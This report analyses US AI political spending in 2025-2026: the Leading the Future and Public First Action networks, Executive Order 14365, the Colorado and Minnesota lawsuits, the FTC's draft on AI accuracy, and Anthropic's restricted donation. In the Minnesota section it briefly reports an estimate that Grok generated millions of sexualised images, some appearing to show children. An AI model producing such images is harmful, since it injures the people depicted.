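
These gifts fall far short of the $125 million that the network said it had raised in the second half of 2025. Its three super PACs reported raising about $51 million and held $49.6 million at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The network put its remaining cash at $70 million, which would mean it had already spent $55 million, but the super PACs had spent less than $1.5 million. Build American AI does not report its finances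 to the FEC and may account for some of the difference, though the campaign it announced cost only $10 million. Much of the $125 million was probably pledges that donors had not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, according to the campaign-finance tracker page *Leading the Future* from Citation Needed.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake, which Andreessen Horowitz also backed, spent $135 million on those elections, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*. The two groups also share staff. Vlasto helped run Fairshake, and so did Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs, according to The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of Leading the Future.

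Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a committee of this kind builds up a very large reserve, then uses it to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward allies in both parties. Its advertisements praise or attack candidates on subjects that voters care about more than AI, such as healthcare or inflation, and don't mention the industry, according to the blogger danieleth in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*.

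Suppose a senator is considering sponsoring a bill to require audits of AI models. The bill would win her few votes, and a super PAC that opposes it could spend $10 million on advertisements about her record on hospital costs. If she has seen this happen to a colleague, she may drop the bill, and the super PAC will have got what it wanted without spending anything on her race.

The size of the reserve therefore matters as much as the spending. Fairshake raised $132.8 million in 2025, a year with few federal elections, and ended it with $191 million, according to the FEC (2026). Its year-end balance was almost five times that of Leading the Future's main committee. Fairshake made no independent expenditures that year and left them to two party committees, Defend American Jobs and Protect Progress. Leading the Future likewise left its advertising for candidates to Think Big and American Mission.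 With separate committees, a network can help a Democrat in one district and a Republican in the next without putting the same name on both candidates' advertisements.

The crypto industry has won favourable regulation since 2024, but it also had a sympathetic president, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to its political spending. The same kind of spending may work less well for AI, because more voters have opinions about it. Brad Carson, one of the founders of Public First Action, told NOTUS that "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public". Candidates can also use attacks to their advantage. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was the network's first target and soon campaigned on that fact.

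### Public First Action and its super PACs

Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced their network on 25 November 2025, the day after Build American AI's campaign began. They wanted to promote AI safety and counter the industry's $100 million effort against basic regulation, according to a news summary from the Institute for Family Studies.

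Gizmodo, summarising a *New York Times* report, wrote that AI safety activists, Anthropic employees of all ranks and donors loosely tied to effective altruism had for some time been discussing how to respond to Leading the Future. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with available money and time, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The organisers joked about calling the network "z16a", which swaps the letters in "a16z", Andreessen Horowitz's nickname. Carson planned to raise about $50 million for the midterms and hoped eventually to match Leading the Future's $100 million.

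Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is the network's parent organisation. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The network registered a bipartisan super PAC, Public First PAC, on 12 December, according to Citation Needed. Defending Our Values PAC (2026) disclosed the connection between the two party committees by listing Jobs and Democracy PAC as a related committee on its FEC registration form.

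At the launch, Carson spoke of guarding against risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity. By February the group's priorities included more public information about AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and regulation of extreme risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*. Because its opposition to preemption is conditional, Public First Action might accept a federal law with demanding safety rules even if it overrode some state laws.

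No outside donor to the network was publicly known before February 2026. The earliest gift in Citation Needed's list of top donors is $50,000 from Public First Action itself, on 24 December 2025. Defending Our Values PAC had $23,571 at the start of 2026. Public First Action has not disclosed who provided its early money.

The blogger danieleth, who favours regulation, still expected the network to be an effective counterweight. In a primary, the first advertisements make an unknown candidate familiar, and each further million dollars achieves less. Polls also showed that voters in both parties wanted more regulation of AI. A politician may hesitate to side with those voters against a rich donor, but a second rich donor who supports the voters' position reduces the risk. The blogger assumed that the network would spend $50 million to $100 million, and at the end of 2025 there was little public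 sign of that money.

### What "OpenAI-aligned" means

Journalists often pair each network with an AI company. The *New York Times* described Leading the Future as "aligned with OpenAI" and Public First as "allied with Anthropic", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*. Other reports go further, such as *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), which refers to super PACs "backed by OpenAI", although it names Brockman as the donor.

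Leading the Future's filing for 2025 lists no gift from OpenAI. The Brockmans gave as individuals. Sledge writes that OpenAI's investors also financed the network, but their money is not OpenAI's, and a venture capital firm such as Andreessen Horowitz has interests in many other companies.

OpenAI has repeatedly denied funding political groups. In February 2026 Lehane told staff that the company would not give to PACs or 501(c)(4)s because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which states that it has made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded PAC. According to the statement, Brockman supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and OpenAI does not direct the network "or have visibility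 into their operations".

Brockman's other donations fit that account. He and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, while the few other OpenAI executives who made political donations in 2025 mostly gave a few thousand dollars, according to Gizmodo (2026). Business Insider (2026) reported that he wrote in late December that the government must "work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" on AI. But his personal views are hard to separate from his company's interests, since OpenAI itself had asked for preemption in March.

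OpenAI's statement also left out Lehane's role in the network. He told WIRED that he had helped set up Leading the Future and generally consulted with Brockman on his political giving, though he was not involved in the group's daily work. People in AI policy believe that Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

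The most direct challenge to OpenAI's account came in May 2026 from Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's Build American AI project. He told Transformer by text message that four entities funded the project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that they deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

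Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. FEC records cannot settle the matter, because Build American AI does not have to name its donors. The records show that Leading the Future gave the group $500,000 in October 2025, a month after receiving the Brockmans' $25 million. The couple may therefore have helped finance Build American AI indirectly.

The network can fairly be called "OpenAI-aligned" because OpenAI's president and his wife supplied about half of its early money, the company's head of global affairs helped start it, and the company wanted much the same policy in 2025. But the term is misleading if it implies that OpenAI paid for the network or controls it. The main evidence for that is Leamer's disputed messages. OpenAI and the network have also differed publicly. Lehane said in 2026 that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics", and the June statement criticised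 astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a popular movement). Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

Anthropic's relationship with its network is more direct. When Carson and Stewart launched the network, the company had not committed any money, and the *Times* expected Anthropic's executives and employees to donate instead. In February 2026 Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, on terms that bar the group from spending it on elections. Citation Needed lists another $3.15 million in donations to the super PACs under Anthropic's name, but all of it came from individual staff members, including $1 million from Amodei. Some of Carson's possible donors worked at OpenAI, so employees' donations don't reliably show what their companies want.

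### What each network discloses

The table shows the two networks at the end of January 2026, before Anthropic's gift.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A super PAC that funds two party super PACs and a 501(c)(4) | A 501(c)(4) with two party super PACs and a bipartisan one |
| Known donors | Andreessen Horowitz ($25 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million), Conway ($500,000), Lonsdale's company ($250,000), Perplex AI ($100,000) | None outside the network |
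| Money | About $51 million in FEC filings for 2025; $125 million by its own count | A goal of about $50 million; $50,000 on record for 2025, from the 501(c)(4) itself |
| Position on preemption | Wants one national policy that overrides state AI laws | Opposes preemption without a strong federal standard |
| Disclosure | Its super PACs name their donors; Build American AI does not | Its super PACs name their donors, but the 501(c)(4) that funds them does not |

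Leading the Future is more open than Public First Action about its election money. Its filings show that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied nearly all of it. Public First Action had named only Anthropic as a donor by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), yet it had already sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Because Anthropic's gift could not go towards elections, Transformer concluded that the whole $5.5 million had come from other donors, whom voters could not identify. Public First Action continued to fund super PACs this way, and by the end of September it had provided about three-quarters of the $20.7 million raised by Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

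This is legal and common in Washington, but awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Public First Action told Transformer that it does not comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly to one of the super PACs, called the arrangement "pretty standard". He said "the OpenAI/a16z PAC" had motivated him to give, so the disputed label has helped Public First raise money.

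In criticizing Leading the Future, Public First spokesman Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez described the midterms as "an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". The group also accuses its rival of claiming to want a federal standard while privately fighting all regulation. Leading the Future's $10 million campaign for a national policy is consistent with both the stated aim and the alleged one, because a policy that overrides state laws could contain strict rules or almost none. In January, Moffatt and Vlasto defended their spending on grounds of economic growth and national security, and warned lawmakers against being "distracted by demagoguery".

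Critics of Public First argue that Anthropic wants rules that would keep new competitors out of the market. The laws on frontier models give this charge limited support, because they cover only companies that train such models. The charge is stronger for a young company that hopes to train its own frontier model, since it would have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic with far less money.

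## The executive order of December 2025 and its enforcement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that those laws create 50 different sets of rules, which are hardest on start-ups, and that they sometimes regulate conduct outside the state's borders. He also said they increasingly force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, citing only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until it did, he wanted federal agencies to act against the most onerous state laws.

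Since an executive order cannot override state law, every instruction in the order relied on a power that an agency already had or might claim. The results after a year were modest. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, still left open whether the effort would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

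### What Trump told each agency to do

| Instruction | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished on 29 April |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Cannot affect any state before the list appears |
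| FCC: consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | The 90 days begin only when the list appears |
| FTC: explain when its deception rules override state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft issued on 1 July; not final by 29 November |
| White House advisers: propose a preemption law to Congress | None | Framework published on 20 March |

According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force through an internal memorandum. The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It needed no new legal power, because the department can already ask federal courts to strike down state laws. Trump suggested that it challenge laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful. The second ground is narrow, because Congress has passed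 no comprehensive AI law under which agencies could write such regulations.

The department went to court more than three months later, when it intervened in Colorado on 24 April. This appears to have been its first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). The department's announcement did not mention the task force, so the task force's role in the case is unclear. In November the department formed another group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

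Other parts of the order depend on the Commerce Department's list of state laws, although publishing the list does not by itself change anyone's rights. Trump based the list on a statute about the department's telecommunications work. The department had to name at least two kinds of law: those that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The second kind could have included California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety information. The department could also name state laws that it thought helped innovation.

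The list was seven weeks late by 29 April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at Jenner & Block. The delay held up the broadband condition, under which the Commerce Department was to make states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds" from the BEAD broadband programme, money for purposes other than building networks. Trump limited the condition to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which leaves open how much the law allows. The Senate had removed a similar condition from his tax bill five months before the order. A state that lost money would probably cite that vote as evidence that Congress had not authorised the condition, although courts are often reluctant to give rejected proposals much weight.

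A less noticed instruction covers other federal grants and does not depend on the list. Trump asked every agency to decide whether it could give discretionary grants only to states without conflicting AI laws. A state with such a law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. Under the order, any law the task force has challenged counts as conflicting, so a state could have to choose between the grant and enforcing its law as soon as the Justice Department sued, before a judge had considered the case.

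The order directed the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This was the instruction most relevant to frontier-model laws such as SB 53, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. It is also among the hardest to carry out, because the FCC would need statutory authority over AI models under the Supreme Court's 1986 ruling against it, and the order cites no statute that grants it. The agency had already raised state AI laws in a proceeding about building wired broadband networks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, filed an objection in that proceeding a week after Trump signed the order.

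### The March framework and the carve-outs

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order had largely set the scope of this request. It required Trump's advisers to recommend a law that would preempt state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation. They could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data-centre infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. They could still propose general reforms to building permits and add further exemptions.

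These carve-outs addressed two of the objections to the 2025 moratorium, about child safety and data centres. But the order did not exempt state laws on frontier models or on the use of AI in hiring and lending. EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The framework was a request with no legal force. Congress has not enacted it, and the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the administration's measures.

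The carve-outs also apply only to what the advisers could recommend to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

### Colorado replaces its law before a court can rule

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. It required the developers of these systems and the companies that used them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

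If a bank bought a system to score loan applicants, the act would have required the developer to tell the bank how it had trained the system and what risks of discrimination the system might carry. The bank would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and tell applicants that the system had played a part in the decision. The act covered both disparate treatment, such as marking applicants down because of their race, and disparate impact, where a system uses the same criteria for everyone but produces worse results for one group.

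Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, shared Governor Polis's doubts about the act. Legislators could not agree on changes, so they postponed it until 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, asked a federal court to block it. The company made four claims, as Cooper and colleagues describe them:

- the act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and discriminating between viewpoints
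- it regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce
- key provisions were too vague
- it violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws.

xAI had already sued California over a law requiring disclosure of training data. The trial court there refused to block the law, and xAI's appeal was pending in April.

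The Justice Department joined the Colorado case on 24 April, arguing only that the act violated equal protection. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. According to its complaint, companies could do this only by distorting their models' outputs and discriminating by race, sex or religion. The department also attacked an exemption for systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology".

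The first argument depends on how a company reduces disparate impact. If a lender added points to the scores of one racial group, the department would have a strong case. The lender might instead stop using postcodes after finding that they reflected race more than the likelihood of repayment. It would then score every applicant by the same rules, perhaps more accurately than before. The department could reply that choosing inputs to change racial outcomes is itself a decision based on race. The act required reasonable care and did not prescribe either method, so a court might have wanted to see how Colorado enforced it.

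The second argument is weak because the exemption had little effect. The exemption excused certain systems from Colorado's act, but a company that used one to discriminate illegally would still have been liable under federal civil rights law.

No court reached the preemption question, partly because neither xAI nor the Justice Department had raised it. They claimed only that the act violated constitutional rights or limits on state power, so a court could have struck it down without finding any conflict with a federal statute. The department did not use the order's argument about interstate commerce either.

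The case also stopped before a judge could rule on the claims the parties did make. After the department intervened, xAI agreed to wait until Weiser had finished writing rules under the act before asking for a preliminary injunction, which would block the act during the lawsuit. In return, Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court decided that request. A judge who approves such an agreement does not decide whether the law is valid, although a headline from the broadcaster NTD, *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law*, makes the approval sound like a defeat for the state.

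On 14 May, almost seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement, S.B. 26-189, which relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled on either suit, according to Broadband Breakfast, and courts do not usually rule on a law that a legislature has replaced.

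The administration could reasonably count this as a success, since the law it disliked most was gone. But the federal government's contribution is hard to measure. Legislators had postponed the act and had been trying to amend it well before the Justice Department intervened. The lawsuits added pressure as the deadline approached, and Cooper and colleagues had predicted that they might prompt another attempt to amend the act.

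### A ban on sexual deepfakes in Minnesota

The Justice Department's next known intervention concerned a much more popular law, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people. Minnesota enacted the ban in May 2026, after legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1 across the two chambers. xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect on 1 August.

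In August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views on a case without becoming a party. The statement invoked Trump's order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department argued that Minnesota defines intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does, so the state's ban would cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, while federal law would not. It also warned states against "excessive measures" that could harm national and economic security.

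By comparing Minnesota's law with federal law, the department came closer to a preemption argument than it had in Colorado. But a difference in breadth does not create a conflict, because a company can obey both laws by refusing to make the images that Minnesota forbids. To find preemption, a court would need some evidence that Congress meant its own definition to limit what states could forbid.

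Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, after the department's filing. xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, which he took as a sign that it did not face irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes him in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The law stayed in force while the case continued, but it could still be struck down.

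The case was politically awkward for the administration because Trump had promised in his order that a national framework would protect children, and had told his advisers to leave state child-safety laws alone. Minnesota defended its ban partly by citing an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

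### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC missed its March deadline by almost four months. On 1 July 2026 its commissioners voted 2-0 to seek public comment on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

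Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) sets out the FTC's argument for preemption. The FTC claims that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems will pursue the customer's goals as accurately as they can. Customers therefore expect truthful answers. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideological one, misleads them and may violate Section 5. Obeying a state law is no defence. If a state law requires such secret steering, it conflicts with Section 5, and federal law prevails.

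Under this theory, the FTC targets deliberate design, so honest mistakes do not count as deception. A company does not violate Section 5 if its chatbot invents a court case because of the limits of the technology, but it may do so by understating how often this happens. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the FTC also does not object when companies block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks. The law firm Steptoe considers the theory a significant extension of the FTC's usual approach, from false claims about a product to how companies build and tune their models.

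Colorado is again the main example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the state had already repealed the rules at the centre of the proposal. This is only partly a criticism of the FTC, because its draft also discusses the replacement law. The agency is concerned that a developer may still be liable when a customer's use of its product leads to discrimination. To protect itself, the developer might quietly adjust its model's answers on loans or job applicants, and customers would not get the accurate predictions they expected.

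In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme"; it does not claim that Section 5 contains an express preemption clause. The FTC's argument therefore depends on conflict preemption, and its weak point is whether a conflict exists. The draft lets a company avoid deception by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system serves other goals as well as accuracy. Suppose a developer adjusts its loan-scoring system to satisfy Colorado's law and displays a notice of this whenever a bank uses the system. The developer has deceived nobody, so it can comply with both laws.

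Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to have an answer, which could be that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5 even if companies can technically obey both. The agency could say that state pressure might lead developers to make many small changes they could not explain fully or consistently, which would make hidden distortion more common. The argument depends on a judge accepting a broad view of what Congress wanted when it banned deceptive practices.

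### EPIC's reply

In its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), filed on 31 July, EPIC asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. It argued that lawmaking belongs to Congress, that Congress has not preempted state AI laws, and that the FTC cannot do so "through an administrative policy statement".

The FTC would likely respond that it is only explaining the effect of a law Congress passed long ago. If a state ordered companies to deceive their customers, Section 5 would override that order whether or not the FTC had published anything. EPIC's objection is stronger against the claim that ordinary anti-discrimination laws require such deception. A policy statement is neither a statute nor a binding regulation, so it cannot create a conflict that Section 5 does not already contain, and a court would have to interpret Section 5 for itself.

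TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, made a similar point in March, before the draft appeared. It wrote that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law", and that state consumer-protection laws have long been valid alongside it unless the two cannot coexist.

EPIC also disputed the FTC's account of what consumers expect. It argued that reasonable people expect companies to follow the law, including state laws against discrimination, so a company that complies deceives nobody. This does not fully answer the FTC's complaint, which is about a lack of disclosure. A loan applicant may expect the bank to obey the law without knowing that a developer has changed how the system scores people. But if secrecy is the problem, requiring disclosure would solve it without removing the state law.

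EPIC's third argument against the FTC relied on Section 5's separate ban on unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which no greater benefit outweighs. A tenant turned down by a biased screening system loses a home and usually has no say in which system the landlord uses. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition, which the agency said had especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. EPIC concluded that the FTC was now discouraging companies from preventing the kind of harm it used to punish. The Rite Aid case supports this only in part, because the FTC had faulted the company for failing to test the accuracy of its matches, and the FTC presents its new draft as protecting accuracy too.

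The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, and two other organisations objected to the draft on First Amendment grounds. They argued that it would have the FTC decide which AI answers are accurate enough, and would allow the agency to pressure companies informally over the views in their models' output. Arnold & Porter expect the agency to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

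The FTC had not adopted a final statement by 29 November. Until a court or Congress acts, a company that ignores a state AI law because of the draft risks enforcement by the state. If the FTC adopts the draft's theory, a company that obeys the law but doesn't tell its users enough could face a federal investigation.

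## February 2026: Anthropic's donation, its terms and what it paid for

Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026, two months after Trump's executive order and less than three months after the group's launch. The company did not mention that the money could not go towards elections, and many reporters assumed it would. The restriction became public in April.

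### What Anthropic announced

In its February post, Anthropic cited two kinds of risk as reasons for the donation. People already misuse AI to automate cyberattacks, and might one day use it to make dangerous weapons. Powerful AI systems might also act in harmful ways that their users did not intend and could not control. To show how fast AI was improving, the company wrote that it had redesigned a difficult hiring test for software engineers several times because successive models beat it.

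Anthropic also gave a political reason, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to organisations that opposed safeguards. It did not name them, but the largest was Leading the Future. It also said there were "no official guardrails in place" and no federal framework in prospect. The first claim is true only of federal law, because California had already passed SB 53.

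The post lists four priorities that Public First Action would pursue with politicians of any party:

- transparency rules that let the public see how frontier AI companies manage risks
- a robust federal framework, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards"
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted regulation of the nearest serious dangers, which the company identified as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

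Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit. It argued that they would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Critics, including some in the White House, accuse the company of seeking rules that suit it.

### The source of the 69 per cent figure

Anthropic cited "recent polling" in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". It did not name the pollster, but the figure and wording match Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone survey of 1,562 adults conducted from 3 to 7 April. Interviewers asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". Sixty-nine per cent said no, 15 per cent said yes and 16 per cent gave no opinion.

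The survey was ten months old when Anthropic cited it, and it predated the House vote on the moratorium. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found slightly stronger support for the company's position, with 74 per cent thinking the government was doing too little, according to GovTech. The 2025 result also gives some support to Anthropic's claim that its priorities are not partisan, since 57 per cent of Republicans and 83 per cent of Democrats answered no.

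But the poll question did not mention preemption, the states or frontier models. People who wanted one strict national law and people who wanted Congress to leave the states alone would both have answered no. The poll shows that most Americans wanted more AI regulation, but not who they thought should write it.

### A conditional position on preemption

Public First Action's second priority allows a federal law to override state laws only if the federal law contains "stronger safeguards". This condition rules out a measure like the 2025 moratorium.

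Anthropic did not specify what those safeguards must be stronger than. If they must be stronger than existing federal law, which had almost no rules for frontier developers, a modest duty to disclose safety information would be enough. If they must be stronger than the state laws that Congress would remove, a federal law would have to demand more than SB 53 does. The second reading fits better with a group that presents state laws as worth defending. Axios left out the comparison, summarising the priority as opposition to preemption "without a strong federal standard".

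Even on the second reading, the condition leaves unclear whether Public First Action should accept a federal law that required independent audits of every frontier model but overrode all state AI laws, including those on hiring and deepfakes. Such a law would strengthen safeguards on frontier models, but many people would lose protection against discrimination and fake sexual images.

The position is close to the one Amodei took in June 2025, when he accepted that Congress could override state disclosure rules once it had set a national standard. In its July 2026 post announcing its second gift, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and asked for governments to have the power to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and ultimately slow or block the release of very dangerous models, as its Advanced AI Framework proposed. The post does not mention preemption,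 but a federal law limited to disclosure, which Amodei had asked for a year earlier, would no longer have met what Anthropic considered adequate safeguards.

### How the restriction became public

In February Anthropic said its gift was for educating the public about AI, promoting safeguards and keeping America ahead. It did not mention elections. Bloomberg Government's headline that day included the words "to Candidates". A week later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic PBC" was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores.

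Reporters had some reason to connect the gift with election campaigns. Public First Action had promised to support candidates who favoured regulation. Bloomberg Government reported that, on the day of the gift, the group announced advertisements supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, and that its affiliated super PAC would run others for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

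The limit became public in mid-April, when a reporter asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed the restriction, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

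On 21 July, Anthropic described the limit more broadly, ruling out the use of either gift to influence any race for "federal, state, or local office". The April wording would have allowed Anthropic's money to help Blackburn's campaign for governor, which is a state office, but the July wording would not. No public evidence shows which donor's money paid for the Blackburn advertisements.

Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that the restriction applied from the start. Its account is plausible because the company had a legal reason to restrict the gift, and the press had raised the problem before Anthropic gave any money.

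The two months of silence probably helped Public First Action. Transformer argued that apparent backing from a rapidly growing AI company made the group look like a credible match for Leading the Future, attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted to support regulation. Fairshake had shown that a political reserve can deter opponents without being spent, and in this case the reserve included money that could not be spent on candidates. No public evidence shows that Anthropic or the group intended to mislead anyone, but neither corrected the prominent reports.

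The confusion continued after the correction. Citation Needed describes the super PAC network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". In September 2026, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, a report by Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants stricter limits on political money, named Anthropic among donors who had together given more than $180 million in "an open effort to elect candidates". Anthropic's gifts may have helped that effort indirectly, but its terms forbid using the money to elect candidates.

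### What the restriction allows and forbids

Federal law bars government contractors from contributing to federal candidates, parties or political committees. In July 2025, Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Before the donation, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* described how a contractor's money might still reach a super PAC through a 501(c)(4) nonprofit.

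Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on political money, told the newspaper that a contractor earmarking a gift for the super PAC in this way would be illegal, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way". Even a direct violation can bring only a small fine. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 donation to a super PAC in the 2020 election cycle. When the newspaper asked, neither Carson nor a spokesperson would promise to refuse Anthropic's money.

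Anthropic gave up this indirect route by restricting its gift. The July terms go further than the contractor ban, which does not cover state and local races. But they are still a private condition on a donation, and voters cannot inspect the group's accounts to check that it complies.

The restriction may also allow advertisements about politicians. Public First Action ran one telling viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer noted that because the advertisement does not tell anyone how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity under IRS rules. It could still improve Gottheimer's reputation in an election year. Whether Anthropic's terms allow its money to be used for such an advertisement depends on how the company and Public First Action interpret the word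 "influence".

### Can restricted money free other money for elections?

Anthropic's gift could increase Public First Action's campaign spending even if the group keeps to Anthropic's terms. Suppose the group had planned to spend $10 million of its other donations on public education. If Anthropic's gift pays for that work, the group can send the $10 million to its super PACs instead.

Under tax law, Anthropic's donations could also let Public First Action spend more on elections, even if the donations themselves fund only education and policy. Election work must not be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must be less than half of all spending. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including Anthropic's first $20 million. If it spent only the $60 million from other donors, it could spend just under $30 million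 on elections. If it also spent Anthropic's eventual $40 million on education and policy, its total would be $100 million and its election limit just under $50 million, an increase of $20 million. This assumes that the $80 million all went to the 501(c)(4) and that none of the other donors restricted their gifts.

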